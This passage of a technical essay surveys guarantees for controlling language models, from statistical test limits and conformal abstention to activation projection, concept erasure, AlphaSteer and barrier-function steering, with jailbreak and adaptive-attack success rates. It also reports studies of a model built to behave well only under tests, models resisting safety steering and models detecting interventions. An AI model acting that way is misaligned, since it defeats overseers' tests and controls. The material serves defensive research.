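The guide also captures meaning poorly. It may accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often someone should shower, because that would be a sensible answer to a question about tax returns. Similarly, domain certification could keep the shop's assistant from discussing tax fraud, but it probably couldn't stop the assistant from wrongly confirming a 90-day returns period, because the right and wrong periods are both on topic.

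### What 3,000 tests can show

Statistical guarantees are available for almost any behaviour that someone can score. Suppose the true failure rate is p, and the operator runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where it limits the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. Failures raise the limit:

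| Failures in 3,000 tests | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

The formula doesn't depend on how the control works, so a prompt, a filter, an adapter and a steering vector that each pass the same 3,000 tests have the same guarantee. Any of them would need to pass about 3 million tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures.

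The guarantee also depends on how the operator runs the tests:

- The tests must be independent. A hundred rewordings each of 30 questions are not 3,000 independent tests.
- They must come from the same distribution as the real requests. A test on ordinary customers gives no limit for attackers, or for next year's customers if they ask about different things.
- The operator must allow for choosing among candidates. If the shop tries ten prompts on the same tests and picks one with no failures, a standard correction raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.18%.
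- The scoring must be right. If a grader missed 38% of failures, like the one that Casey and colleagues checked, the true limit would be 0.16%.

The last condition applies to more elaborate certificates too. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges that each of its certificates depends on the people or models that make the underlying judgements.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of statistics to choose the prompt for a filter. The operator sets the highest acceptable share of missed attacks, and the method looks for a prompt that meets this limit with 90% confidence while blocking as few harmless requests as possible. In a test on one set of attacks, with GPT-4o mini as the filter, 58% of harmless requests got through when the limit was 10%, and 86% when it was 30%. These are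 loose limits for a security filter, and the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt or try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

It is sometimes easier to prove that a control fails than to prove that it works. Nazeri and colleagues search a model's possible answers to one prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The chance of harm is at least this total, because any harmful answers they missed would add to it. *BEAVER* (2025) also computes limits for individual prompts, then samples prompts to estimate how many are risky. For Llama-3.3-70B, it found that at least 46% of the prompts in a test of secure programming exceeded a set level of risk. An operator could use such a result to reject a control before paying for thousands of tests.

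### Controlling errors by declining to answer

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that controls an error rate. Suppose the shop has 99 known attacks, and its filter scores each one higher the more harmless it looks. The shop sorts these scores from low to high and blocks every request that scores no higher than the 95th. If a new attack comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the filter catches it with a probability of at least 95%. This holds however poor the scores are, but poor scores make the filter block more harmless requests.

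This 95% is an average over possible sets of known attacks, so the threshold from a particular set can fall short of it. A related method, learn-then-test, gives a limit that holds with a stated confidence, and Jawad and colleagues build on this method.

The same idea can be used to decide when a model should decline to answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for controlling the error rate among the questions the model answers, which is the rate customers see. If a model answers ten questions out of 100 and gets five wrong, its error rate is 5% of all questions but 50% of those it answered.

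Lower error rates require more refusals. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof that a model with error rate μ must decline at least this share of questions to reach a target α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

With the shop's prompt, the assistant failed to correct 13% of false claims. To get this down to 5% of the requests it answers, it would have to decline at least 8.4% of requests with false claims, and more if it also declined some it would have got right.

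*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Its method adjusts the rule for declining to answer as feedback arrives, and the error rate approaches the target even if an adversary chooses the feedback. But the possible excess over the target shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests. Making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many requests, so early users get little protection.

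### What a check on text can settle

The available guarantee depends mostly on the property that the operator wants to control:

| Property | Can a check settle it? | Best available guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Format, such as valid JSON | Yes | Hard |
| Words on a fixed list | Yes | Hard |
| Permitted actions | Yes, if software can see and stop each one | Hard |
| Subject | Partly | A limit for each text that holds for every prompt |
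| Truth, or harm to a reader | Not in general | Statistical, and only as good as the scoring |
| Intent or deception | No | None from text alone |

Intent is in the last row because the same text can have different causes. An assistant that tells a customer "the returns period is 90 days" may have made a mistake, may be flattering the customer, or may have been trained to mislead. A check on the text alone cannot distinguish these cases.

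More conversations can help separate these explanations, unless the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, in that case, a limited number of conversations can't establish what the model is disposed to do. The researchers also built a version of Llama-3 that standard tests could not distinguish from a well-behaved model, although it followed a different policy outside the tests. The proof leaves open whether evidence from inside the model would be enough.

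Amer and colleagues warn against concluding from Rice's theorem that nobody can ever detect deception, because the theorem applies only to a precisely defined property of programs. For many purposes, the shop can count how often the assistant confirms a 90-day returns period and set a limit on that rate, without determining whether deception is the cause.

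## What controls on activations can guarantee

A control on activations is a formula that software applies to every token, so it is sometimes possible to prove what the result will be for any prompt without running a test. By contrast, no filter that judges meaning is perfect, and establishing a statistical limit takes thousands of tests. The proofs for activation controls concern quantities inside the model, and proving results closer to the model's behaviour requires more assumptions.

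### Projection and capping

Projection subtracts (h·d)d from an activation h, so the component that remains along d is

(h − (h·d)d)·d = h·d − (h·d)(d·d) = 0

because d has length 1 and so d·d = 1. This holds for every h, so it also holds for every prompt, including an attacker's.

The proof assumes only that the software applies the edit to every token and that d has length 1. If an operator stored a vector that was 10% too long, a component of 2 would become −0.42 instead of 0. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that avoids this error by dividing by the vector's squared length. Rounding still leaves a tiny remainder.

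Capping at τ leaves the component

h·d − max(0, h·d − τ)

which equals h·d if that is below τ, and τ otherwise. The component therefore never exceeds τ, and a floor works the same way in the other direction. Addition offers no such limit. It moves the component by a fixed amount, so a prompt that starts far enough along d still ends up far along it.

Two caps can interfere if their directions are not orthogonal. Take d₁ = (1, 0) with a cap of 1, d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) with a cap of 0, and an activation h = (3, 1). The components of h along d₁ and d₂ are 3 and −1, so only the first cap applies, and it changes h to (1, 1). But the component along d₂ is now 0.2, which exceeds the second cap. Correcting that gives (1.12, 0.84), which exceeds the first cap. An operator who wants both limits to hold has to enforce them together.

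The guarantee covers one direction, d, at one point in the computation. Later layers can add a component along d again unless the operator has built the projection into all the weights. The model may also represent the same concept along other directions, which the projection does not remove.

### Erasing a concept from every linear classifier

*LEACE* (2023) removes a concept from activations so that no linear classifier, such as a simple probe, can recover it from any direction. It changes the activations as little as possible.

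Suppose the shop wants to erase whether a customer is a regular. Let z be 1 for regulars and 0 for new customers. The paper proves that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts z better than a constant guess does, under any convex loss (a penalty for errors whose graph never curves downwards, such as squared error).
- The average activation is the same for regulars and new customers.
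- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with z.

The last two conditions are equivalent because, for the number xᵢ,

Cov(xᵢ, z) = P(z = 1) · (mean of xᵢ among regulars − mean of xᵢ overall)

By Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average penalty under a convex loss is at least as high as it would be if each activation were replaced by its group's average. If the groups have equal averages, that replacement would give the classifier the same input every time, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

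Many edits satisfy the covariance condition. LEACE picks the one with the smallest average squared change. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that covaries with z, and undoes the rescaling. Here is a small example:

| Customer | Original | After LEACE | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Regular | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
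| New | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| New | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The averages are originally (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the covariances with z are 0.5 and 0. Both edits make the averages equal. Projection sets the first number to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE keeps the part of the first number that the second predicts, and its average squared change is 1.

In this example the two groups become identical, but LEACE guarantees only that their averages match. If the regulars' values were −2 and 2 and the new customers' were −1 and 1, both averages would be 0, but a classifier that squared its input would still separate the groups perfectly.

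*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative, because equal averages don't stop it from ranking one group above the other. Suppose four regulars have the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four new customers all have 0. Both averages are 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight customers correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. An operator who checks LEACE by measuring a probe's accuracy could therefore find it above chance even when the theorem holds.

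LEACE equalises averages that the operator estimated from a sample of requests, so its guarantee also depends on later requests resembling that sample. If customers start to write differently, the averages may differ again. Projection avoids this problem because it fixes the component for each request separately.

*LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the method at each layer in turn. A later method, SPLINCE, gives the same protection and also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label, such as what the customer is asking about. Distributional erasure aims to make the activations independent of the concept, which would prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering it too. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares LEACE and SPLINCE with RLACE, an earlier method that trains an eraser against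 a linear classifier trained to recover the concept.

### Leaving harmless requests unchanged

A refusal vector that acts on every request also affects harmless ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a different vector from each activation:

h + λΔh

They want Δh to be zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. They construct Δ as follows:

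1. Collect activations from harmless prompts and make them the columns of a matrix H. The requirement is ΔH = 0.
2. Find the eigenvectors u of HHᵀ whose eigenvalue is 0. For these, |Hᵀu|² = uᵀHHᵀu = 0, so u is at right angles to every harmless activation in the sample.
3. Let P be the projection onto those directions, which gives PH = 0.
4. Set Δ = MP. Then ΔH = MPH = 0, whatever M is.
5. Choose M by regression, so that MPh is close to r for a sample of harmful prompts.

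Suppose the harmless activations are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0). P then keeps only the third number. A new request at (3, 5, 0) wasn't in the sample, but it gets no steering because it is a combination of the two sampled activations. A jailbreak at (1, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2) after P, and M turns that into r.

With real activations, the guarantee is only approximate because a large sample usually varies at least slightly in every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. In the example, a harmless request at (3, 5, 0.1) would get 5% of r. An operator can calculate the average of |Ph|² left over on the sample by dividing the sum of the discarded eigenvalues by the number of harmless prompts.

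There is no matching guarantee for harmful requests, since M comes from a regression that may fit new attacks badly. The exemption also applies to any activation in the harmless region, so the method does not steer an attack whose activation falls there.

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions. The utility score averages four tests, covering general instructions, two sets of maths problems and harmless requests that look dangerous:

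| Model | Control | Attacks blocked | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48% | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 92% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21% | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97% | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 25% | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fixed refusal vector | 99% | 2.4 |
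| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98% | 62.4 |

The constraint preserved nearly all of the utility lost with the fixed vector. A rival method with a yes-or-no gate scored 0% on both maths tests with all three models, apparently because the gate misclassified maths problems as attacks. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where it blocked only 63% of attacks written in cipher. Sheng and colleagues don't know how well it works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

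### Keeping activations inside a region

A cap keeps an activation on one side of a flat boundary. Several flat boundaries together can enclose a region called a polytope. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn such a region from examples that people or software have labelled safe or unsafe. When an activation h falls outside it, their method looks for the nearest replacement h′ such that

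φₖ·f(h′) ≤ ξₖ for every boundary k

where f is a small trained layer that separates different safety concepts, and φₖ and ξₖ are the learned direction and limit of each boundary.

An exact solution would put every edited activation inside the region, whatever the prompt. It would also solve the problem of overlapping caps by enforcing all the limits at once. But Chen and colleagues take only a few steps of an approximate search, so the version they tested doesn't have this guarantee. They also acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how well the learned region matches real safety.

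In tests, the average success rate across nine kinds of attack still fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. General knowledge scores barely changed, but Ministral often wrote incoherent text when attacked.

Tran and colleagues use barrier functions, which engineers developed to keep machines such as robots within safe limits. A barrier function b is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The controller must satisfy

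rate of change of b ≥ −αb

Near the boundary b is small, so the rule lets it fall only slowly. Therefore b at time t is at least b(0)·e^(−αt), so b never reaches zero if b(0) is positive. If the activation starts outside, the same rule brings it back towards the boundary.

BarrierSteer trains small neural networks as barrier functions, so its boundaries can be curved. It also merges several of them into one function:

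B = −(1/κ) · ln(sum of e^(−κbₖ))

If B is at least 0, the sum is at most 1, so each term is at most 1 and every bₖ is at least 0. The merged region is therefore safe by every individual standard, though slightly smaller than it needs to be.

The theorem approximates the local direction of movement by the difference between the activations at two successive tokens, and holds only where that approximation is good. It also allows slow corrections. At α = 0.01, the setting in the main tests, a violation has to halve only about every 69 tokens. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing what people mean by safe, and that it isn't a worst-case guarantee about text.

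They compared their method with projection and with Chen and colleagues' polytope. Each cell gives the success rate of nine ordinary kinds of attack, then that of an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defence:

| Model | No control | Projection | Polytope | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 70% | 13.6% / 32% | 8.0% / 67% | 0.0% / 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 74% | 51.8% / 80% | 23.9% / 70% | 0.8% / 20% |
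| Llama2-7B | 6.1% / 72% | 3.2% / 80% | 6.9% / 76% | 1.3% / 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 62% | 17.0% / 60% | 5.4% / 63% | 0.7% / 25% |

The polytope did much worse on Ministral in Tran and colleagues' tests than in Chen and colleagues' own. One likely reason is that Tran and colleagues kept whole types of harmful behaviour out of the training data, which makes the test harder. Projection has the strongest proof of the three methods, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often with it than without it on two of the four models.

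BarrierSteer also reduced Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on school maths from 25% to 13%. Raising α to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on that model from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of the harmless requests in one test.

It isn't clear whether the boundaries need to be curved. When Tran and colleagues replaced their curved barriers with flat ones, the rate of harmful answers in one test rose from 0.9% to 2.9%. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), however, reports suggestive evidence that two planes are enough to separate its safety categories. But it uses the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations, and classifying text is easier than steering a model.

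An ordinary barrier lets the activation come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error could push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove that a different function can maintain a margin. Let s be the distance from a toxicity limit and ε the margin. They use a penalty such as

V = log(s / (s − ε))

which grows without limit as s approaches ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.4 at s = 0.3, 2.4 at s = 0.11 and 4.6 at s = 0.101. The controller keeps V below a fixed value, so s can never reach ε.

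The proof applies to an idealised transformer in which depth is continuous, the controller can change the first token's activation by any amount, and no words are sampled. The starting state must also be outside the margin and not moving towards it too fast. Singh and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't cover deployed models. In their simulation of a transformer with two tokens, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. But 1.3% of the 150 runs still entered the margin, probably because the simulation moved in small steps rather than continuously.

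### A bound on behaviour and its price

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive a bound on the model's answers. They score behaviour as

B = P(aligned answer) − P(misaligned answer)

which runs from −1 to 1. The bound needs two assumptions about a steering vector applied with strength r:

- The change that reaches the final activation has size λr, so it grows in proportion to the strength.
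- For each unit of that change, the score of every aligned answer rises by at least Δ more than the score of every misaligned one.

The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(Δλr). In terms of B, this gives

B ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + artanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the score without steering, tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, and artanh is its inverse. (The published formula has Δλr without the 2, which amounts to measuring Δ on a different scale.) The bound approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a misaligned answer always keeps some probability.

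Another theorem shows what happens to usefulness. It assumes that on questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, the vector adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest tokens. Noise of size x multiplies the weight of some wrong answers by e^x and others by e^(−x). The average of these two factors is about 1 + x²/2, so wrong answers gain weight overall, in proportion to the square of the strength. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, then

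P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + k²r²/2))

where k measures how much noise each unit of strength adds, and c is a number up to 1 that allows for slack in the bound. The statement itself holds only with a certain probability, which is 80% if it covers the ten likeliest tokens.

For an attack that gets misaligned answers 75% of the time, and an ordinary question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, the formulas give the following limits with Δλ = 1, k = 0.5 and c = 1:

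| Strength r | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 | 48% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 98% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 40% |

Weak steering looks worthwhile in the table because behaviour improves quickly while the last column, an upper bound on usefulness, hardly falls. The bound proves that strong steering must reduce usefulness, but weak steering may reduce it by more than the table shows.

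Wolf and colleagues tested both theorems on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They made one less harmful or racist and the other more so. Behaviour followed the S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of B. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell roughly in proportion to the square of the strength, and had fallen only slightly at 2.5.

The assumption about Δ is the weakest part of the theorem. Fitting the curve to the measured behaviour gave a Δλ between 0.5 and 3, but a direct measurement gave only 0.1 to 0.3. The direct measurement compared the averages of the two groups of answers, whereas the theorem requires every aligned answer to become more likely relative to every misaligned one. Wolf and colleagues do give a version of the theorem for vectors that separate the answers imperfectly.

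Wolf and colleagues conclude that steering can guarantee an aligned answer under any attack, which their earlier theorem suggests a prompt can't do. For each attack that meets the assumptions, some strength is enough, but the guarantee is limited because the operator has to choose the strength before seeing the attack. If an attack made misaligned answers a million times as likely as aligned ones, getting 99% aligned answers would take a strength of about 18 with the values in the table. At that strength, the model would answer at most 17% of the ordinary questions correctly. The assumption that the change grows in proportion to the strength, r, might also fail there, since they observed it only at small strengths.

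### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a prompt almost surely can't put a model into the same state as steering does. This may matter to operators of hosted models, whose users can send only text.

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all possible prompts fit in a numbered list. Each prompt produces one activation at each position, so these activations also fit in a numbered list, and together they take up no volume in the continuous space of activations. If someone adds a random vector to an activation, the probability of landing exactly on one of the listed points is zero, just as a random real number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a ratio of two whole numbers.

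Operators compute steering vectors from the model itself, so the vectors aren't random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the model's weights as the random element:

1. With common designs, an activation is a very smooth function of the weights (the technical term is real-analytic). A difference-of-means vector is a sum and difference of activations, so it is too.
2. The squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation is then also such a function.
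3. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
4. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random starting weights therefore give an exact match with probability zero.
5. Earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that a finite amount of ordinary training doesn't undo this kind of result.

An attacker who could choose the vector might force the activations to match at one token, but a further theorem shows that they would almost surely differ at the next.

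The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has about 10^19,700 possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some prompts must share an activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover rounding, although their experiments gave similar results on a model with 4-bit weights. They also leave open how close a prompt can come, because the theorem treats two activations as different even if they differ by only a billionth.

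The experiments covered three models with up to about a billion parameters and used ten prompts for a vector that removes refusal and ten for one that adds an evil persona. An algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that matched the activations exactly. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which then produced unsteered answers.

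This search covers only prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also placed up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

The theorem therefore shows that the mechanisms differ, but not that the behaviours do, because many different activations lead to the same next token. For example, if two tokens score 5 and 2 in one state and 5.1 and 2.3 in another, the model picks the first token both times at temperature 0. Mishra and colleagues overstate their case when they write that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour, because their own results include prompts that produce much the same behaviour.

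Mishra and colleagues are right that a successful steering attack doesn't prove that users could do the same with text, but it doesn't rule that out either. Making Llama-3-8B begin its answer with the word "Here" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% that steering achieved. On a version trained to resist attacks on its activations, this never worked, while steering still succeeded 91% of the time.

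### Which inputs the proofs cover

The shop could promise, without testing, that its assistant's activation at layer 26 will never exceed a cap along the sycophancy direction, whatever customers write. A statistical limit on the assistant's failures would apply only to customers like those in the tests. Projection and exact enforcement of a polytope also cover every input, and Mishra and colleagues' theorem covers every prompt. The other results are narrower. LEACE's applies to a population of requests, AlphaSteer's applies to activations that resemble its harmless sample, and Wolf and colleagues' bound applies to prompts for which the vector separates good answers from bad.

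All of these guarantees except Wolf and colleagues' bound describe an internal quantity, such as a component, a distance from a boundary or the success of a linear classifier. A guarantee about such a quantity does not establish whether the assistant will give the right returns period, which is what the customer wants to know.

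## Whether a guarantee about activations carries over to behaviour

To get from the proof about its sycophancy cap to a promise that the assistant won't confirm a false 90-day returns period, the shop needs five further premises:

1. The capped direction captures sycophancy.
2. The model doesn't also encode sycophancy elsewhere, or in a form that isn't linear.
3. Later layers don't rebuild what the cap removed.
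4. The wrong answer depends on sycophancy.
5. All of this holds for messages that nobody has tested.

The proof about the cap doesn't support any of these five premises, so the shop needs separate evidence for each. If the shop were 90% sure of each premise, and its doubts were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five were true. If any premise is false, the cap may still reduce wrong answers, but the proof no longer establishes anything about them.

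### Concepts with several directions

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions it takes to control refusal in two small open models. Control meant that adding the directions made the model refuse harmless requests and projecting them out stopped it from refusing. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but even five didn't reliably control refusals by a model instructed to turn down every request.

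A direction labelled "refusal" can therefore cover one cause of refusal and miss another. Sycophancy could likewise have one direction for giving in when a customer disputes a fact and another for praising the customer's taste.

The proof extends easily to removing all the directions. If P is the projection onto the space that they span, then (I − P)h has no component along any of them. But the operator has to know when it has found them all. Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well, so finding one that works doesn't show that it is the only one. In the smaller model, removing three or more directions also began to make answers incoherent.

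### A concept that linear erasure leaves untouched

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The concept is their product, x₁x₂:

| Activation | Concept x₁x₂ | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | max(0, −x₁ − x₂) | Sum of the last two, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
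| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both values of the concept. This already satisfies the condition that LEACE enforces, so the smallest edit that meets it changes nothing. But the last column equals the concept in every row, and a simple feed-forward block can compute that column by taking weighted sums, replacing negative results with zero, and taking a weighted sum again.

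Even the final softmax can leak the concept. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) give four possible outputs the scores α(x₁ + x₂), α(−x₁ + x₂), α(−x₁ − x₂) and α(x₁ − x₂). With α = 5, the activation (1, 1) produces scores of 10, 0, −10 and 0, so the first output has a probability of 99.99%. Each activation has a different most likely output, so anyone who sees the output can work out the concept. They also prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a linear classifier with only two outputs can't leak the concept in this way.

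*LEACE* acknowledges that if no classifier of a given kind can predict a concept from the activations, the model can't use the concept either, provided that those classifiers are expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers are much less expressive than the remaining layers of a transformer. The paper defends its focus on them by citing evidence from interpretability research that networks often encode features linearly, so nonlinear methods may be unnecessary.

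A concept can also survive an edit through other information that correlates with it. For example, if regular customers mostly ask about loyalty points, an edit that keeps the subject of the question also keeps a clue about whether the customer is a regular. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* therefore uses a nonlinear probe and separate probes for each task category in addition to its linear test.

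A better defence is to erase the concept nonlinearly. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that turns each activation into a code, and a decoder that reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept's value. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the concept, no classifier can recover the concept from the code, and the code keeps all the other information in the activation. In the product example, the code could be x₁, because x₁ is independent of the product and multiplying the two gives x₂.

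The proof assumes that the activation's other information is independent of the concept, which the loyalty-point example violates. Training also may not reach the ideal conditions. In a test on biographies, one classifier predicted a person's gender from the codes with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, while another still identified the person's profession with 74% accuracy. At a similar level of erasure, the best earlier method reached 56% to 61% on professions. Such results depend on the classifier used. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that protection against one nonlinear classifier didn't transfer to others.

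Putting the erased activation back into a running model causes further problems. *MANCE* (2026) points out that one leading method can change the activation's length, so the next layer can't use the result directly. Simai and colleagues steered a model away from toxic text by adding only the difference between two decoded versions of the activation, because replacing whole activations would have let reconstruction errors build up. This cut average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074 at the lowest strength reported, but it leaves in place whatever the decoder failed to reconstruct, so the proof no longer applies exactly.

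### Later layers that repair or resist an edit

Researchers first saw networks compensate for damage in experiments that disabled whole components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer and found that another partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, though the repair was imperfect and noisy.

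*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests the projection formula. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times. Projecting out a concept's direction during only the second loop of one such model left every answer correct, because later loops recomputed the missing content. Removing ten directions at once was harder to undo. In an ordinary Qwen model, 72% of answers stayed correct after one direction was removed and 64% after ten were, compared with 97% in a control.

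Models can also recover from steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the steering was still on. It recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 14.8% when the prompt included an instruction to get back on track if it went off topic. Four smaller models recovered in under 1% of steered answers. Without steering, no model restarted an answer in 7,892 trials.

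Much of this recovery seems to be a reaction to the text, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered one did. But after a correction, the steered model stayed on topic better than its recent words alone could explain. McKenzie and colleagues warn that such resistance could also weaken steering an operator adds for safety, since the model can't distinguish helpful steering from an attack.

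Safety training can make a model less responsive to steering. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 8B towards toxic summaries, the steering had no effect below a strength of 2, and above it the text became incoherent. With a smaller Llama model, the same kind of steering worked at moderate strengths when the prompt asked for the same thing. The effect of a fixed edit therefore depended on the prompt.

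Later layers could still compute the same concept along a different direction, as in the product example, even after the usual remedy of editing every layer or building the projection into all the weights.

### Models that detect an intervention

A steered model may also react to the steering itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. In one trial, Lindsey added a vector computed from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

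Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that some details in the answers may be invented.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models with 500 concepts. With the standard prompt, the models detected some injections and never reported one that hadn't happened. The researchers traced detection to features just after the injection. These features respond to many different vectors and suppress later features that normally produce the answer "No". The models lacked this ability before their final training, and it appeared when that training compared better and worse answers. Projecting out the refusal direction raised detection in Gemma 3 27B from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. An operator who removed that direction to reduce refusals would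 probably not think to test for this side effect.

A model can have such a reaction without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its intermediate activations contained clear signs that it had detected one. After the model received a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

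Researchers disagree about what these results mean. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect an anomaly without reliably knowing which concept caused it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether detection is more than sensitivity to irregular activations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that, in small models, a general shift towards answering "Yes" explained the whole effect. Even if models are only crudely sensitive to steering, a steered model may differ from the original in more than the target trait, so an operator doesn't need to settle this disagreement.

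A model that detects an intervention can still be steered by it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect steering, and the best reached a detection rate of 95.5% with no false positives. The fine-tuned models were easier to steer than the originals. The clearest practical consequence is for safety tests, where a laboratory that suppresses a model's recognition of the test can't assume that the model won't detect the suppression.

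### Whether the behaviour depends on the direction

The assistant might confirm a 90-day period because someone left an old policy document in its prompt, and even a perfect cap on sycophancy would not prevent this.

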